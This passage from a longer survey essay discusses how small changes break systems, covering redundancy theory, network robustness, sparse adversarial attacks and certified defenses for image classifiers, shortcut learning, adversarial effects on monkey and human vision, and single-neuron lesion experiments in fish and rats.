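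The assumptions are demanding, however. Coordinates can be any real number, with unlimited precision, while an actual pixel has a fixed range. The equations must have solutions at every step, which is very likely for weights without special structure but not guaranteed. Shamir and colleagues also had no proof that the procedure always reaches its destination, since it could take ever smaller steps and approach a point short of it.

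Keeping pixel values within their valid range can make an attack much less successful. In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) tested an existing attack that ignored this limit. It fooled an image classifier almost every time by changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels, but when they clipped the altered pixels to the valid range, the success rate fell to 13%. Their own method stays within the range. It treats the boundary between two classes as locally flat, changes the pixel with the largest weight first, and moves to the next when that pixel reaches its limit.

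### The output problem

Besides exploiting close contests between many parts, a small change can break a redundant system at a single final component where all its routes meet. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952 lectures, published in 1956), von Neumann asked how to build a dependable machine from parts that sometimes fail. He pointed out that a single final neuron produces each output, so the machine cannot be more reliable than that neuron.

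Suppose that three routes can each support a behavior and that each fails 10% of the time, independently of the others. All three fail together only 0.1% of the time. If their signals pass through an output gate that fails 1% of the time, the chance that the system fails is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)(1 - 0.01) \approx 1.1\%$$

The gate causes about nine in ten of these failures. Adding seven more routes would make it almost impossible for all the routes to fail at once, but the system would still fail 1% of the time because of the gate.

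Von Neumann also analyzed systems that take a majority vote among three copies of a machine. If each copy errs with probability $\eta$ and the component that counts the votes errs with probability $\varepsilon$, the error rate after the vote is at most

$$\eta^{*} = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3)$$

If the copies err 10% of the time and the counter that tallies their votes errs 1% of the time, the voted result is wrong about 3.7% of the time. Further rounds of copying and voting bring the error rate close to 1.03%, but no lower. If the counter errs one time in six or more often, voting gives no lasting improvement.

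His solution was to remove the single output. In *multiplexing*, a bundle of many lines carries each message, and the message counts as a yes if nearly all the lines are active. If a bundle has 100 lines that each err independently 1% of the time, and the system tolerates ten wrong lines, more than ten will be wrong in fewer than one in ten million messages. Damage to one or several randomly chosen lines then has no effect on the message.

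Such a design still requires fairly good components. Warren McCulloch, a pioneer of neural network theory, recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his results because they required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain. The calculations also depend on errors being independent. If a shared fault disables all three routes 1% of the time, their joint failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, even with a perfect output gate.

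### Random damage and targeted damage

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási measured how much it matters which nodes are removed from a network. They compared two kinds of network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one kind, nearly all nodes had a similar number of links. In the other, called *scale-free*, most nodes had few links and a few hubs had very many. They removed nodes either at random or starting with those that had the most links, and recorded the average length of the shortest path between the remaining nodes.

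Removing 5% of the nodes at random did not change the scale-free network's average path length, but removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. In the more uniform network, path lengths rose steadily and by about the same amount under either method. The scale-free network would therefore look very robust if tested only with random removal, and very fragile if tested only by removing hubs.

Albert and colleagues found a similar contrast in a map of 6,209 networks that make up the Internet. Randomly removing 2.5% of them did not change the average path length, while removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. *A critical look at power law modelling of the Internet* (2009) objects that the real Internet is structured differently from the model, that disabling an entire member network is unrealistic and perhaps impossible, and that data may not be able to travel along a path shown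 on the map. The result is therefore stronger evidence about graphs than about Internet outages.

Not all scale-free networks tolerate random damage. In *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures*, Link, LaViolette and colleagues studied a large class of these networks in which many nodes have only one link. When each node in an Internet-like network had a 50% chance of deletion, only about a quarter of the surviving nodes stayed connected in one large cluster.

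The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle proposed that design can make a system both robust and fragile. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, they modeled a forest as a square grid in which each site is empty or has a tree. A spark burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it. They arranged the empty sites to save as many trees as possible, given where sparks usually fall. The best layouts had dense blocks of trees separated by firebreaks, and over 90% of the grid still had trees after an average spark.

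These forests withstood the expected sparks far better than random ones. But a single tree in a firebreak could let fire spread into the next block. Small changes to a random forest made no such difference, because it had no carefully placed barriers. In *Complexity and robustness* (2002), Carlson and Doyle call such systems "robust yet fragile" and argue that the two properties reinforce each other.

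They even treat extreme sensitivity to small rearrangements as a sign that a system is highly structured. This is almost the reverse of inferring that a behavior is shallow because a tiny change breaks it. The sign isn't conclusive, since a dictatorship is also extremely sensitive to one change and has almost no structure. But the forest model refutes the claim that elaborate systems always survive small changes.

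Designers can choose to accept less fragility. Newman, Girvan and Farmer showed in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* that a designer who puts more weight on avoiding total ruin can get a more robust forest. Carlson and Doyle likewise noted that designers can protect against flaws in the firebreaks by giving up some yield.

### The effect of search

Finding a rare weakness takes either many attempts or good information about where to look. The linear classifier with three large weights and 1,000 small ones has about 168 million possible sets of three inputs, and only one of those sets flips the answer, so a random choice would almost certainly miss it. An exhaustive search would find it, as would someone who could read the weights and pick the three largest.

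If each candidate has an independent chance $p$ of breaking a behavior, the chance that at least one of $N$ candidates does so is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If one in a million changes breaks the behavior, a search that tries changes at random has about a 63% chance of finding one within a million attempts and a 99% chance within five million. The success of a long search is therefore weak evidence that such changes are common. To estimate how common they are, an experimenter needs to know how many candidates the search tried, how it chose them, and how often random changes of the same size succeed.

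Allowing combinations increases the number of candidates very quickly. Shamir and colleagues considered 20 flat boundaries that divide the input space into about a million regions. Changing one coordinate can reach a chosen region only if it moves the input the right way relative to all 20 boundaries. If the directions are random, each coordinate has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of doing this, so the input needs about a million coordinates before one is likely to work.

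When two coordinates can change, the required number of coordinates falls to about 250. Those 250 coordinates form 31,125 pairs, and each pair can produce 40 patterns of movement, depending on how far and in which direction each coordinate moves. In Shamir and colleagues' experiments, these pairs covered about 35% of the patterns needed, and coverage rose rapidly toward 100% as they added coordinates.

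Search can also produce misleading results when measurements are noisy. If a researcher ranks a million neurons by a score that is pure noise from a bell curve, the top neuron will typically score almost five standard deviations above the average. Testing the chosen neuron again on fresh inputs guards against mistaking such noise for an effect. If silencing it still breaks the behavior, the effect is real, but the researcher has learned little about the other neurons, because this one was selected from a million for its high score.

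### Systems that resist small changes

These theorems do not imply that every system is equally fragile, because the results for the cube assume that every list of inputs is equally likely, or at least that the inputs vary independently. Diochnos and colleagues state that their bounds do not cover the distributions that produce images or voices, and *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) likewise leaves open whether robust classifiers exist for such data. The assumption matters even for majority vote. If 6,001 of the 10,001 voters favor yes and 4,000 favor no, reversing the result takes 1,001 switches instead of about 40.

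Some rules also resist particular kinds of interference much better than others. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani cite functions by Ajtai and Linial in which no group of up to order $n/(\log n)^2$ inputs can change the chance of either answer more than slightly. In a majority vote, a group of a few times $\sqrt{n}$ inputs can nearly always force the result. With a trillion inputs, and ignoring constant factors, those group sizes are about 600 million for the Ajtai and Linial functions and one million for majority vote.

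This is compatible with majority vote being the hardest balanced rule to overturn on the cube, because the two results concern different attackers. On the cube, the attacker sees all the inputs before choosing which to change, while in the results about groups, the attacker must choose one group in advance and use it in every case. An experimenter who alters different pixels in each image resembles the first attacker, and one who silences the same neurons for every input resembles the second, so a system may withstand one kind of experiment and fail the other.

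When a function very rarely gives a particular answer, controlling even a very large group of its inputs may do little to make that answer more likely. Kahn and Kalai (2013), in *Functions without influential coalitions*, constructed functions that very rarely output yes, and for which controlling a group of nearly half the inputs hardly raises the chance of a yes.

Shamir and colleagues describe a case where no small change is decisive. One region contains the inputs with all coordinates below 1, and another contains those with all coordinates above 2. Moving between them requires changing every coordinate. Separating the regions in this way takes $2n$ flat boundaries, two for each coordinate, whereas the 20 boundaries in the earlier example leave most regions only two changes apart.

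## Sparse adversarial examples in machine, monkey and human vision

The theorems about nearby mistakes assume that the parts of an input vary independently. Because the pixels of a photograph don't, we need experiments to find out how few pixels have to change for a classifier to mislabel it. A *sparse adversarial example* is an input changed in very few places so that a classifier gets it wrong. The extreme case is the one-pixel attack, which changes a single pixel.

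### The one-pixel attack

Su and colleagues gave their search program the probabilities that a classifier assigned to each class, but not the classifier's weights. Each candidate change was a set of five numbers, two for a pixel's position and three for its new red, green and blue values. The search method, *differential evolution*, began with 400 random candidates. In each round it combined existing candidates into 400 new ones, and a new candidate replaced its parent if it raised the probability of a chosen wrong class more than its parent did. The search ran for at most 100 rounds.

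The researchers attacked three image-recognition networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel color photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. They first tested 500 images per network from a version of CIFAR-10 on the competition website Kaggle that includes blurred, rotated and otherwise degraded pictures. Changing one pixel succeeded on 64% to 73% of these images, but the sample included some that the networks already misclassified. When the researchers used only original CIFAR-10 images that the networks classified correctly, the success rate fell to between 23% and 35%.

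They also tried random changes, giving a random pixel a random color:

| Network | Search, Kaggle images | Random changes, Kaggle images | Search, correctly classified original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 69% | 50% | 23% |
| Network in Network | 73% | 42% | 35% |
| VGG16 | 64% | 16% | 31% |

VGG16 looks much more robust than the other two networks under random changes, but only slightly more robust under a directed search. On the original images, it was more vulnerable than the all-convolutional network.

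Su and colleagues concluded that damaging pixels are quite common in the first two networks. How common is unclear, because they describe 100 random tries per image in one place and 80,000 evaluations in another. For an even chance of finding a damaging change in an image, about 0.7% of single-pixel changes would have to work with 100 tries, but fewer than one in 100,000 with 80,000 tries.

The test on larger pictures used 150 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, at 227 by 227 pixels. The target was AlexNet, an older network that classified 57% of test images correctly. Changing one pixel was enough to make it misclassify 16% of the photographs, though it gave the winning wrong class an average probability of only 23%. The search tried no more candidates than before, although the pictures had 50 times as many pixels, so a longer search might have succeeded more often.

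On average, the attack changed a pixel's color values by 123 to 158 levels out of a possible 255. The resulting mistakes followed a pattern. Images of cats could be misclassified as dogs much more easily than as automobiles, although one picture of a dog could be misclassified as any of the nine other classes.

### The smallest number of pixels

Most correctly classified images survived the one-pixel search, and later researchers asked how many pixels those images would need. Formally, they wanted

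$$d_0(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_0 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $\delta$ is the change to image $x$, and $\|\delta\|_0$ counts the pixels that change. The altered image must also stay within the valid range of colors. The distance $d_0(x)$ is the smallest number of pixels that must change to cause an error. Finding it exactly is NP-hard (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024, *σ-zero*), so attacks rely on approximations. A successful attack gives an upper limit on the distance, which a better search may lower.

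The SparseFool method of Modas and colleagues changed the label of every ImageNet photograph they tried, on each of four networks. It altered a median of 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels, depending on the network, and 0.2% of a 224 by 224 picture is about 100 pixels. Setting a similar number of randomly chosen color values to their extremes changed the label only 10% to 18% of the time.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, got lower pixel counts with a simple method. Their program CornerSearch tries every pixel in each of eight extreme colors, ranks these changes by how far they shift the scores, and then combines high-ranked changes. It starts with two pixels and adds more until the label changes or it reaches a limit.

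| Images | Pixels per image | Median changed by CornerSearch | Median changed by SparseFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 2 | 12 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes) | 50,176 | 50 | 101 |

Although SparseFool and CornerSearch attacked the same networks, the CIFAR-10 network looks six times as robust under SparseFool as under CornerSearch. However, CornerSearch failed on about 7% of the ImageNet pictures and 3% of the digits, where it reached its pixel limit before it succeeded.

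Researchers also count changes differently. A color pixel consists of three numbers, and some researchers count each number separately. Césaire, Schott and colleagues (2020) did this in *Stochastic sparse adversarial attacks*, so they recorded a median of 30 changes for an attack with a budget of 10 pixels.

An attack must alter more pixels if the change has to be hard to see. A few pixels in clashing colors stand out, so Modas and colleagues also limited how far each color value could move. Limits looser than about 25 levels out of 255 made little difference, but with tighter limits the attack had to change more pixels. In *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021) let each color value move by at most 5% of its range, or about 13 levels. Their attack then changed an average of 72 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image and 387 of the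 roughly 268,000 in an ImageNet image. Forcing a particular wrong class took an average of 165 changes on CIFAR-10 and 2,706 on ImageNet.

Croce and Hein set a stricter limit based on what people notice. Their second attack adjusts each pixel's brightness according to how much the neighboring pixels vary, and it avoids areas of uniform color and horizontal or vertical edges. In one of their examples, the visible attack changed 0.04% of the pixels and the hidden one changed 2.7%. Hidden attacks also succeeded less often, on about 50% to 70% of images for ordinary networks.

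### Attacks, defenses and guarantees since 2024

Newer attacks search more efficiently. Counting changed values gives a program no hint about which way to move, because the count jumps by whole numbers. In *σ-zero*, Cinà and colleagues replaced the count with a smooth approximation:

$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}$$

With a small $\sigma$ such as 0.001, each term is 0 for an unchanged value and close to 1 for a substantially changed one. The program can follow this function's slope while it looks for an error. In a comparison with 11 other attacks on 18 networks, this attack generally needed fewer changes and less computation.

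*Sparse-PGD* (2024) describes another attack, which adjusts the choice of pixels and the size of each change separately and restarts when the choice gets stuck. The paper combines two versions of this attack with an earlier random search into one test, which counts an image as robust only if all three attacks fail. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) changes groups of pixels instead of scattered ones and controls how much each pixel changes. *SegPAR* (2026) attacks programs that assign a class to every part of a picture rather than a single label to the whole.

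The most direct defense is *adversarial training*, in which developers attack a network during training and teach it the right answers for the attacked images. *Sparse-PGD* does this with a 20-step version of its own attack. Another defense is to detect altered images. In *USAD* (2026), statistical tests detected attacks on 10, 20, 50 or 100 pixels with a power of 1.000 in nearly every setting, meaning they missed practically none. Such a detector can block altered images, but it doesn't change how small an alteration is enough to make the classifier err.

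Unlike a failed attack, a *certificate* proves that no error is nearby, because it covers every allowed change, including those that no attack tried. There are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose 5 pixels from a 784-pixel image, and each pixel can take any brightness, so a verification program checks large groups of changes at once. For each group, it calculates a lower limit on the gap between the right class's score and every other score. If the limit is above zero, no change in that group can alter the answer.

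*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) improved these limits. For a linear function, the worst change to $t$ pixels combines the $t$ largest contributions, as in the earlier linear classifier example. Using this rule at each step of the calculation made the leading exact verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest tests.

Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FocusBranch*, went further by splitting each unproved group into smaller ones, with an exact solver as a last resort. They certified 99.8% of the candidate images against 3-pixel changes and 86.6% against 5-pixel changes, where a candidate is a correctly classified image with no known attack of that size. Their results for one network with 512 neurons, trained to resist sparse changes and tested on 100 handwritten digits, show how attacks and certificates together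 locate the nearest error:

| Pixels an attacker may change | Images with a known attack | Images proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| 4 | 28 | 70 | 2 |
| 5 | 43 | 52 | 5 |
| 6 | 54 | 29 | 17 |

The attacks and proofs settle every case for 3-pixel changes, which can make the model misclassify 10 of the 100 digits but not the other 90. For 6-pixel changes, 17 digits remain unresolved.

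These guarantees cover small networks and small pictures. Most of the 13 networks classified digits, and the largest had about 35,000 neurons. The CIFAR-10 test involved ten photographs and changes of up to 3 pixels. The network classified nine of the photographs correctly. Four of those had known attacks, and the program certified four of the other five. Exact verification for ordinary-sized photographs is still a long way off.

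### Robust on one measure, fragile on another

Knowing the distance to the nearest error in pixels doesn't settle the distance on other measures. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) notes that a network vulnerable to the usual attacks may withstand a one-pixel attack, and the reverse. Croce and Hein's training experiments show how large such differences can be. They trained CIFAR-10 networks to resist different kinds of change and measured how many of 500 test images each network still classified correctly under attack:

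| Changes used in training | Correct when up to 10 pixels take any color | Correct when up to 100 pixels change in hidden ways |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 27.6% |
| Tiny changes to every pixel | 10.8% | 50.4% |
| Large changes to a few pixels | 46.0% | 34.6% |
| Hidden changes to some pixels | 5.6% | 62.8% |

In the first test, the network trained on large changes to a few pixels did eight times as well as the one trained on hidden changes. In the second test, it did about half as well.

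Training a handwritten-digit network against tiny changes to every pixel seems to have made it more vulnerable to an attack that changes only a few. When CornerSearch could change 15 pixels, the specially trained network got none of the digits right, while an ordinary network got 9.2% right. Against SparseFool, however, the specially trained network kept 96% accuracy and the ordinary one only 41%, so an evaluator who used SparseFool alone would have reported a great improvement.

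Training can also improve a network's robustness on a measure it didn't target. Modas and colleagues found that an attack had to change 2.44% of an image's pixels to fool a CIFAR-10 network trained against tiny changes to every pixel, compared with 1.27% for an ordinary network. They considered this a slight gain, although the number of pixels nearly doubled. Which measure matters in practice depends on the changes a system will meet.

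### Brittle patterns that predict labels

None of these distances shows whether a classifier relies on superficial cues. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the patterns that tiny changes exploit are accidents of a particular network and carry no real information about the images.

Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Take a training image, choose a class at random, and alter the image slightly until a trained network assigns it to that class.
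2. Label the altered image with the new class. To a person, most of the images now have the wrong label, such as a picture of a dog with the label "cat".
3. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels.
4. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new network got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives about 10%, and 87.9% right on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. If the alterations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one should have done no better than guessing. Since the classes were random, the visible content of the training pictures was almost no guide to the labels. The new network must have learned mainly from patterns in the tiny alterations, and those patterns also occur in real pictures of each class.

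A harder version of the experiment ruled out the possibility that the networks' accuracy came from the visible objects. Instead of choosing the new class at random, the researchers relabeled each class as the next one, so that every airplane, for example, became an "automobile". A network that learned from the visible object would then call real airplanes automobiles and fail the final test. The networks trained this way still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet classes.

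Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns *non-robust features*. These features help predict the label in normal pictures, but a small, deliberate change can make them indicate another class. Modas and colleagues saw something similar in their sparse attacks. When changing a few pixels caused a bird to be classified as an airplane, the changed pixels often resembled parts of an airplane, such as wings or a tail. Changes that produced the label "deer" often resembled antlers.

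Some adversarial examples don't exploit predictive features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran constructed tiny changes that fooled one network but not others. New networks trained on the altered images and their wrong labels learned nothing that helped with ordinary pictures. A fragile answer may therefore come from a useful pattern or from a quirk of one network, and the break alone doesn't show which. Ilyas and colleagues spread slight changes across whole images, so their experiments don't establish how often one-pixel attacks exploit predictive features.

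### Nearby errors and ordinary mistakes under noise

Some researchers have explained adversarial examples without supposing that classifiers learn anything odd. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) connected adversarial examples to the mistakes a classifier makes on pictures with added random noise.

Suppose that the noise shifts every color value by a random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, its distance from the original picture is

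$$d = -\sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve, so that $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) \approx -2.33$. Distance here means ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes.

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 color values. If $\sigma$ is a tenth of the full brightness range, a typical noisy copy is about 39 units from the original. If the classifier gets 1% of these copies wrong, the formula puts the nearest error 0.23 units away, about 170 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Only one direction leads straight to the boundary, and nearly all of the noise's length lies in the other 150,527 directions.

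The original picture could be further from an error if the boundary is curved. But a theorem about Gaussian noise guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 units of an error, whatever the boundary's shape. Ford and colleagues also found that the nearest errors in real classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were at roughly the distances expected for a flat boundary. Training that improved accuracy under noise tended to improve resistance to adversarial changes, and vice versa.

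On this account, a fairly good classifier that still makes some mistakes should be breakable by tiny changes. Removing such changes requires extraordinary accuracy. For a flat boundary to be 1 unit away in the same example, the classifier would have to misclassify fewer than one in $10^{23}$ noisy copies. A nearby error is evidence that the classifier is less accurate than that, which could be true even if it relies on all the right features.

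The argument is about straight-line distance, so it doesn't directly predict how many pixels an attacker must change. It also doesn't rule out that a classifier relies on superficial cues, because such a classifier could have the same error rate under noise as one that uses the right features.

### The case from shortcut learning

Researchers who think image classifiers often rely on superficial cues have better evidence than small image changes that make a classifier fail. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions, such as a change of setting. In one example, a network recognizes cows on grass but not on a beach because it has learned to use the background.

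Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) separated texture, a suspected cue, from shape in *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* by making pictures with the shape of one object and the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, while a standard ImageNet network chose it 22% of the time.

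The researchers then trained the same type of network on pictures whose textures no longer indicated the class. This network classified by shape 81% of the time. So the architecture could use shape, but ordinary training had done little to favor it.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained networks on X-rays from particular hospitals and tested them on X-rays from others. Accuracy was significantly lower at the outside hospitals in three of five comparisons. The networks could also identify an X-ray's hospital system almost perfectly. Since pneumonia was much more common in some hospitals' images than in others', a network could improve its score by recognizing the hospital.

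The texture experiment tests a particular cue with large, easily visible changes, rather than searching for the smallest change that breaks the behavior. A one-pixel attack could succeed against a network that recognizes objects by shape, and its success would not be evidence that the network used texture.

The results of Ilyas and colleagues are compatible with this criticism. Their test pictures came from the same collections as the original training pictures, so the brittle patterns were informative there but might fail elsewhere. A feature that predicts labels well in one collection is still a shortcut if it predicts them poorly in new settings.

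### Monkey neurons and human judgments

If a tiny change that breaks a behavior proved that the processing behind it was shallow, the same test should apply to animals. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) applied it to monkeys in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region that helps recognize objects.

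Researchers can't directly calculate a living neuron's sensitivity to each pixel, as they can with an artificial network. The team therefore recorded neurons while monkeys viewed many pictures, and built an artificial network that predicted the neurons' responses. They used this network to calculate small changes to the pictures that should alter the responses as much as possible. Then they showed the monkeys the altered pictures and measured how the real neurons responded.

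The responses changed substantially. For image changes of the same size, the neurons were about as sensitive as the corresponding artificial units in adversarially trained networks. This comparison probably understates the neurons' sensitivity, because an imperfect stand-in will miss some of the most effective changes. Yet monkeys recognize objects reliably. Their judgments draw on many neurons, so a change that strongly affects one neuron need not affect the judgment, and Guo and colleagues did not show that these image changes altered the monkeys' judgments.

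Small changes can also influence what people report. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two altered copies of the same photograph. In one example, the photograph showed a vase, and artificial networks would classify one copy as a cat and the other as a truck. People had unlimited time to say which copy looked more like a cat, though both still looked like a vase.

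People reliably gave the expected answer more often than the 50% that random choice would produce, even when no color value had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. Both copies had been changed by the same maximum amount, so people could not have done this just by noticing which picture had been altered. But the effect was a modest bias in a forced choice, and people did not start seeing vases as cats.

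Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) produced much stronger effects in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. They used artificial networks to alter pictures and asked people what the pictures showed. Changes designed with ordinary networks hardly affected the answers, but changes of the same overall size designed with adversarially trained networks often led people to report a different category, and the researchers could steer them toward a category chosen in advance.

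The two tests differed only in the choice of network. The first kind of change had little effect on people, and researchers had long taken this as a sign that human vision is stable within that distance of a photograph. The second kind showed that human answers could change at the same distance, and that researchers had been searching in the wrong directions. If a small breaking change showed that a classifier never learned its concepts, it would show the same about the people in this experiment.

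These studies differed in how large a change they counted as "small". Gaziv and colleagues allowed a straight-line distance of up to about 30 units in pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or an average of around 20 levels out of 255 per color value. The smallest limit in the study by Veerabadran and colleagues was 2 levels, and moving every value by that much gives a distance of only about 3 units. Ordinary artificial networks often fail at less than 1 unit. People are therefore still far more stable than ordinary networks against the smallest changes, and are more similar to networks trained to resist them.

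The search was also unequal. An attacker can calculate exactly how an artificial network responds to every pixel and try thousands of candidates on the network itself, but has to use a stand-in for a brain and can show each person only a limited number of pictures. So failing to change people's answers is weaker evidence of robustness than failing to change a network's answers after a direct search.

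An artificial network receives each pixel as an exact number, while a person sees a screen through moving eyes, which blur fine detail and sample the same point many times. None of these three studies tested single-pixel changes on monkeys or people, so they offer no biological comparison for the 23% to 35% success rates that Su and colleagues found.

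## Removing and stimulating single cells in nervous systems

Researchers can also remove or stimulate parts of a nervous system, and they have long disagreed about what the results prove. In October 1846, an unsigned review called *The Brain and Its Physiology* discussed a book of the same name by Daniel Noble, who thought experiments on the brains of living animals revealed little. The reviewer defended the experiments and argued that if an animal keeps a function after losing an entire organ, the function can't depend on that organ. When the function disappeared, however, the reviewer considered the evidence "less satisfactory" and thought it needed careful sifting.

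In one of the review's examples, the anatomist Charles Bell cut a nerve on both sides of a donkey's face. The donkey bent down to some oats but didn't pick them up, even when they touched its lip, and Bell concluded that it could no longer move the lip. Everyone who repeated the experiment saw the same behavior, but Bell's explanation was wrong. Other physiologists later showed that cutting this nerve removes feeling and leaves movement intact. The donkey made no effort to take the oats because it could not feel them.

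Evidence from preserved functions has limits too. The phrenologist Johann Spurzheim argued that one half of the brain can often do the work of both when the other is damaged, just as a person who loses an eye still sees with the other. According to *Observations on the Structure of the Brain*, he would accept a case of brain damage as evidence against his theory only if the patient had lost matching parts of both halves and kept every mental power. The 1846 reviewer's rule also applies only if the experimenter has removed the entire organ, which can be hard to confirm even for a single cell.

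### The Mauthner cell

The Mauthner cell is the largest neuron known in the vertebrate brain. A fish has two, one on each side of the brain. Each has a cell body, which contains the nucleus, and an *axon*, a long fiber that carries signals to other cells. When one fires, muscles on the opposite side of the body contract, which bends the fish and starts a rapid escape.

For decades, researchers destroyed the giant cell's body and found that fish could still escape rapidly. Many took this as evidence of redundancy and suggested that smaller neurons of a similar type could do the same job. Some proposed that the giant cell had a different function, such as switching off competing movements.

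Hecker, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *Removing a single neuron in a vertebrate brain*, found another explanation. They destroyed the cell body in zebrafish larvae with a laser, then repeatedly examined what was left of the cell and tested how the same larvae reacted to a sudden vibration. The axon survived long after the cell body had gone, and it could still start fast escapes. What mattered was the *initial segment*, the stretch of axon nearest the cell body, where other neurons could still pass signals to the axon:

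| What remained of the cell | Fast escapes | Chance of responding |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cell | Yes | Normal |
| Axon, including its initial segment | Yes | Much lower |
| Axon without its initial segment | None | Much lower |
| Nothing | None | Much lower |

The initial segment disappeared at least 20 hours earlier in some larvae than in others, so the researchers could separate the effect of losing it from the effect of time since the laser treatment. The loss of fast escapes corresponded to the state of the axon. The researchers had also chosen a vibration that activated the smaller neurons, which gave those neurons an opportunity to compensate.

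A laser might harm a larva in other ways, so Hecker and colleagues removed only one of the two Mauthner cells from some larvae and compared each animal's escapes to the left and right. General damage would have affected both sides. Escapes that could use the remaining cell were as frequent and started as quickly as those of untreated siblings. Escapes that would have used the missing cell were rarer and had a longer *latency*, the time between the stimulus and the first visible movement. The comparison involved only five treated larvae, which made 43 escapes without a Mauthner cell.

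Hecker and colleagues tested whether Mauthner cells help fish larvae survive damselfly nymphs, which eat them in the wild. Each of 11 nymphs shared a tank with four larvae whose Mauthner cells had both been removed with a laser and four ordinary larvae. After seven hours, the nymphs had caught significantly more of the larvae without the cells. In 13 other tanks, the laser had removed two neurons from another part of the brain in four of the larvae, and the nymphs caught no more of these than of the untreated larvae. The test shows that the cell helps larvae survive this predator's strikes. Earlier researchers had doubted that a short latency helps a fish much, and some argued that a difference of about 4 milliseconds in average latency would move the fish by only a few millimeters. Hecker and colleagues noted that fast escapes may be of little help against predators that suck in their prey.

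The loss was also permanent. Larvae that had lost one cell grew up among untreated siblings, and the team tested 13 of the adults at least five months later, without knowing which cell each fish lacked. Across 515 escapes, those that could not use a Mauthner cell were still much less common than escapes to the other side, and they still started later and turned more slowly.

Removing the cell eliminated only the fastest kind of escape, although the paper's title refers to abolishing an essential behavior. Fish without the cell still escaped sometimes, but later and more slowly. Measuring latency revealed the complete loss of the fastest escapes, which would have looked like a partial loss of escape if the experiment had recorded only whether a fish moved.

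Hecker and colleagues call the Mauthner cells "true bottlenecks", meaning that the fast escape depends on them, but the term doesn't describe how many other parts the escape needs. Sensory neurons must also detect the threat, and other neurons and muscles must bend the body. Parts of a single Mauthner cell also have different roles, since the cell body makes a response more likely while the initial segment is essential for a fast one.

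The earlier researchers had seen real escapes but were mistaken about what they had removed. The same thing seems to have happened in research on starburst amacrine cells, which help the retina detect the direction of movement. Experiments that destroyed the cells with a laser suggested that the retina could detect direction without them. When researchers later removed the cells completely with a genetic method, the retina became worse at detecting direction.

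### Temporary silencing and permanent lesions

A *lesion* is lasting damage to part of the nervous system. Researchers can also silence a part temporarily with drugs or with *optogenetics*, which makes neurons sensitive to light so that light can turn them on or off. Lesioning a part and temporarily silencing it can lead to opposite conclusions about it.

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat developed its own precise sequence of movements. They then injected the motor cortex, which helps control movement, with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons for a few hours. The five rats they tested could no longer perform the task properly.

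Rats with much larger, permanent lesions in the motor cortex performed the skill normally when researchers tested them 5 to 10 days later, so the drug's effect does not prove that the skill needs the motor cortex. The rats had not practiced in the meantime, so they could not have relearned the task using other parts of the brain. One rat went through both procedures. Its performance collapsed under the lowest dose of the drug but was normal ten days after a lesion.

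According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the discovery began when the neuroscientist Bence Ölveczky accidentally damaged a rat's motor cortex while injecting the drug, then decided to destroy the area permanently to see whether the effect was the same.

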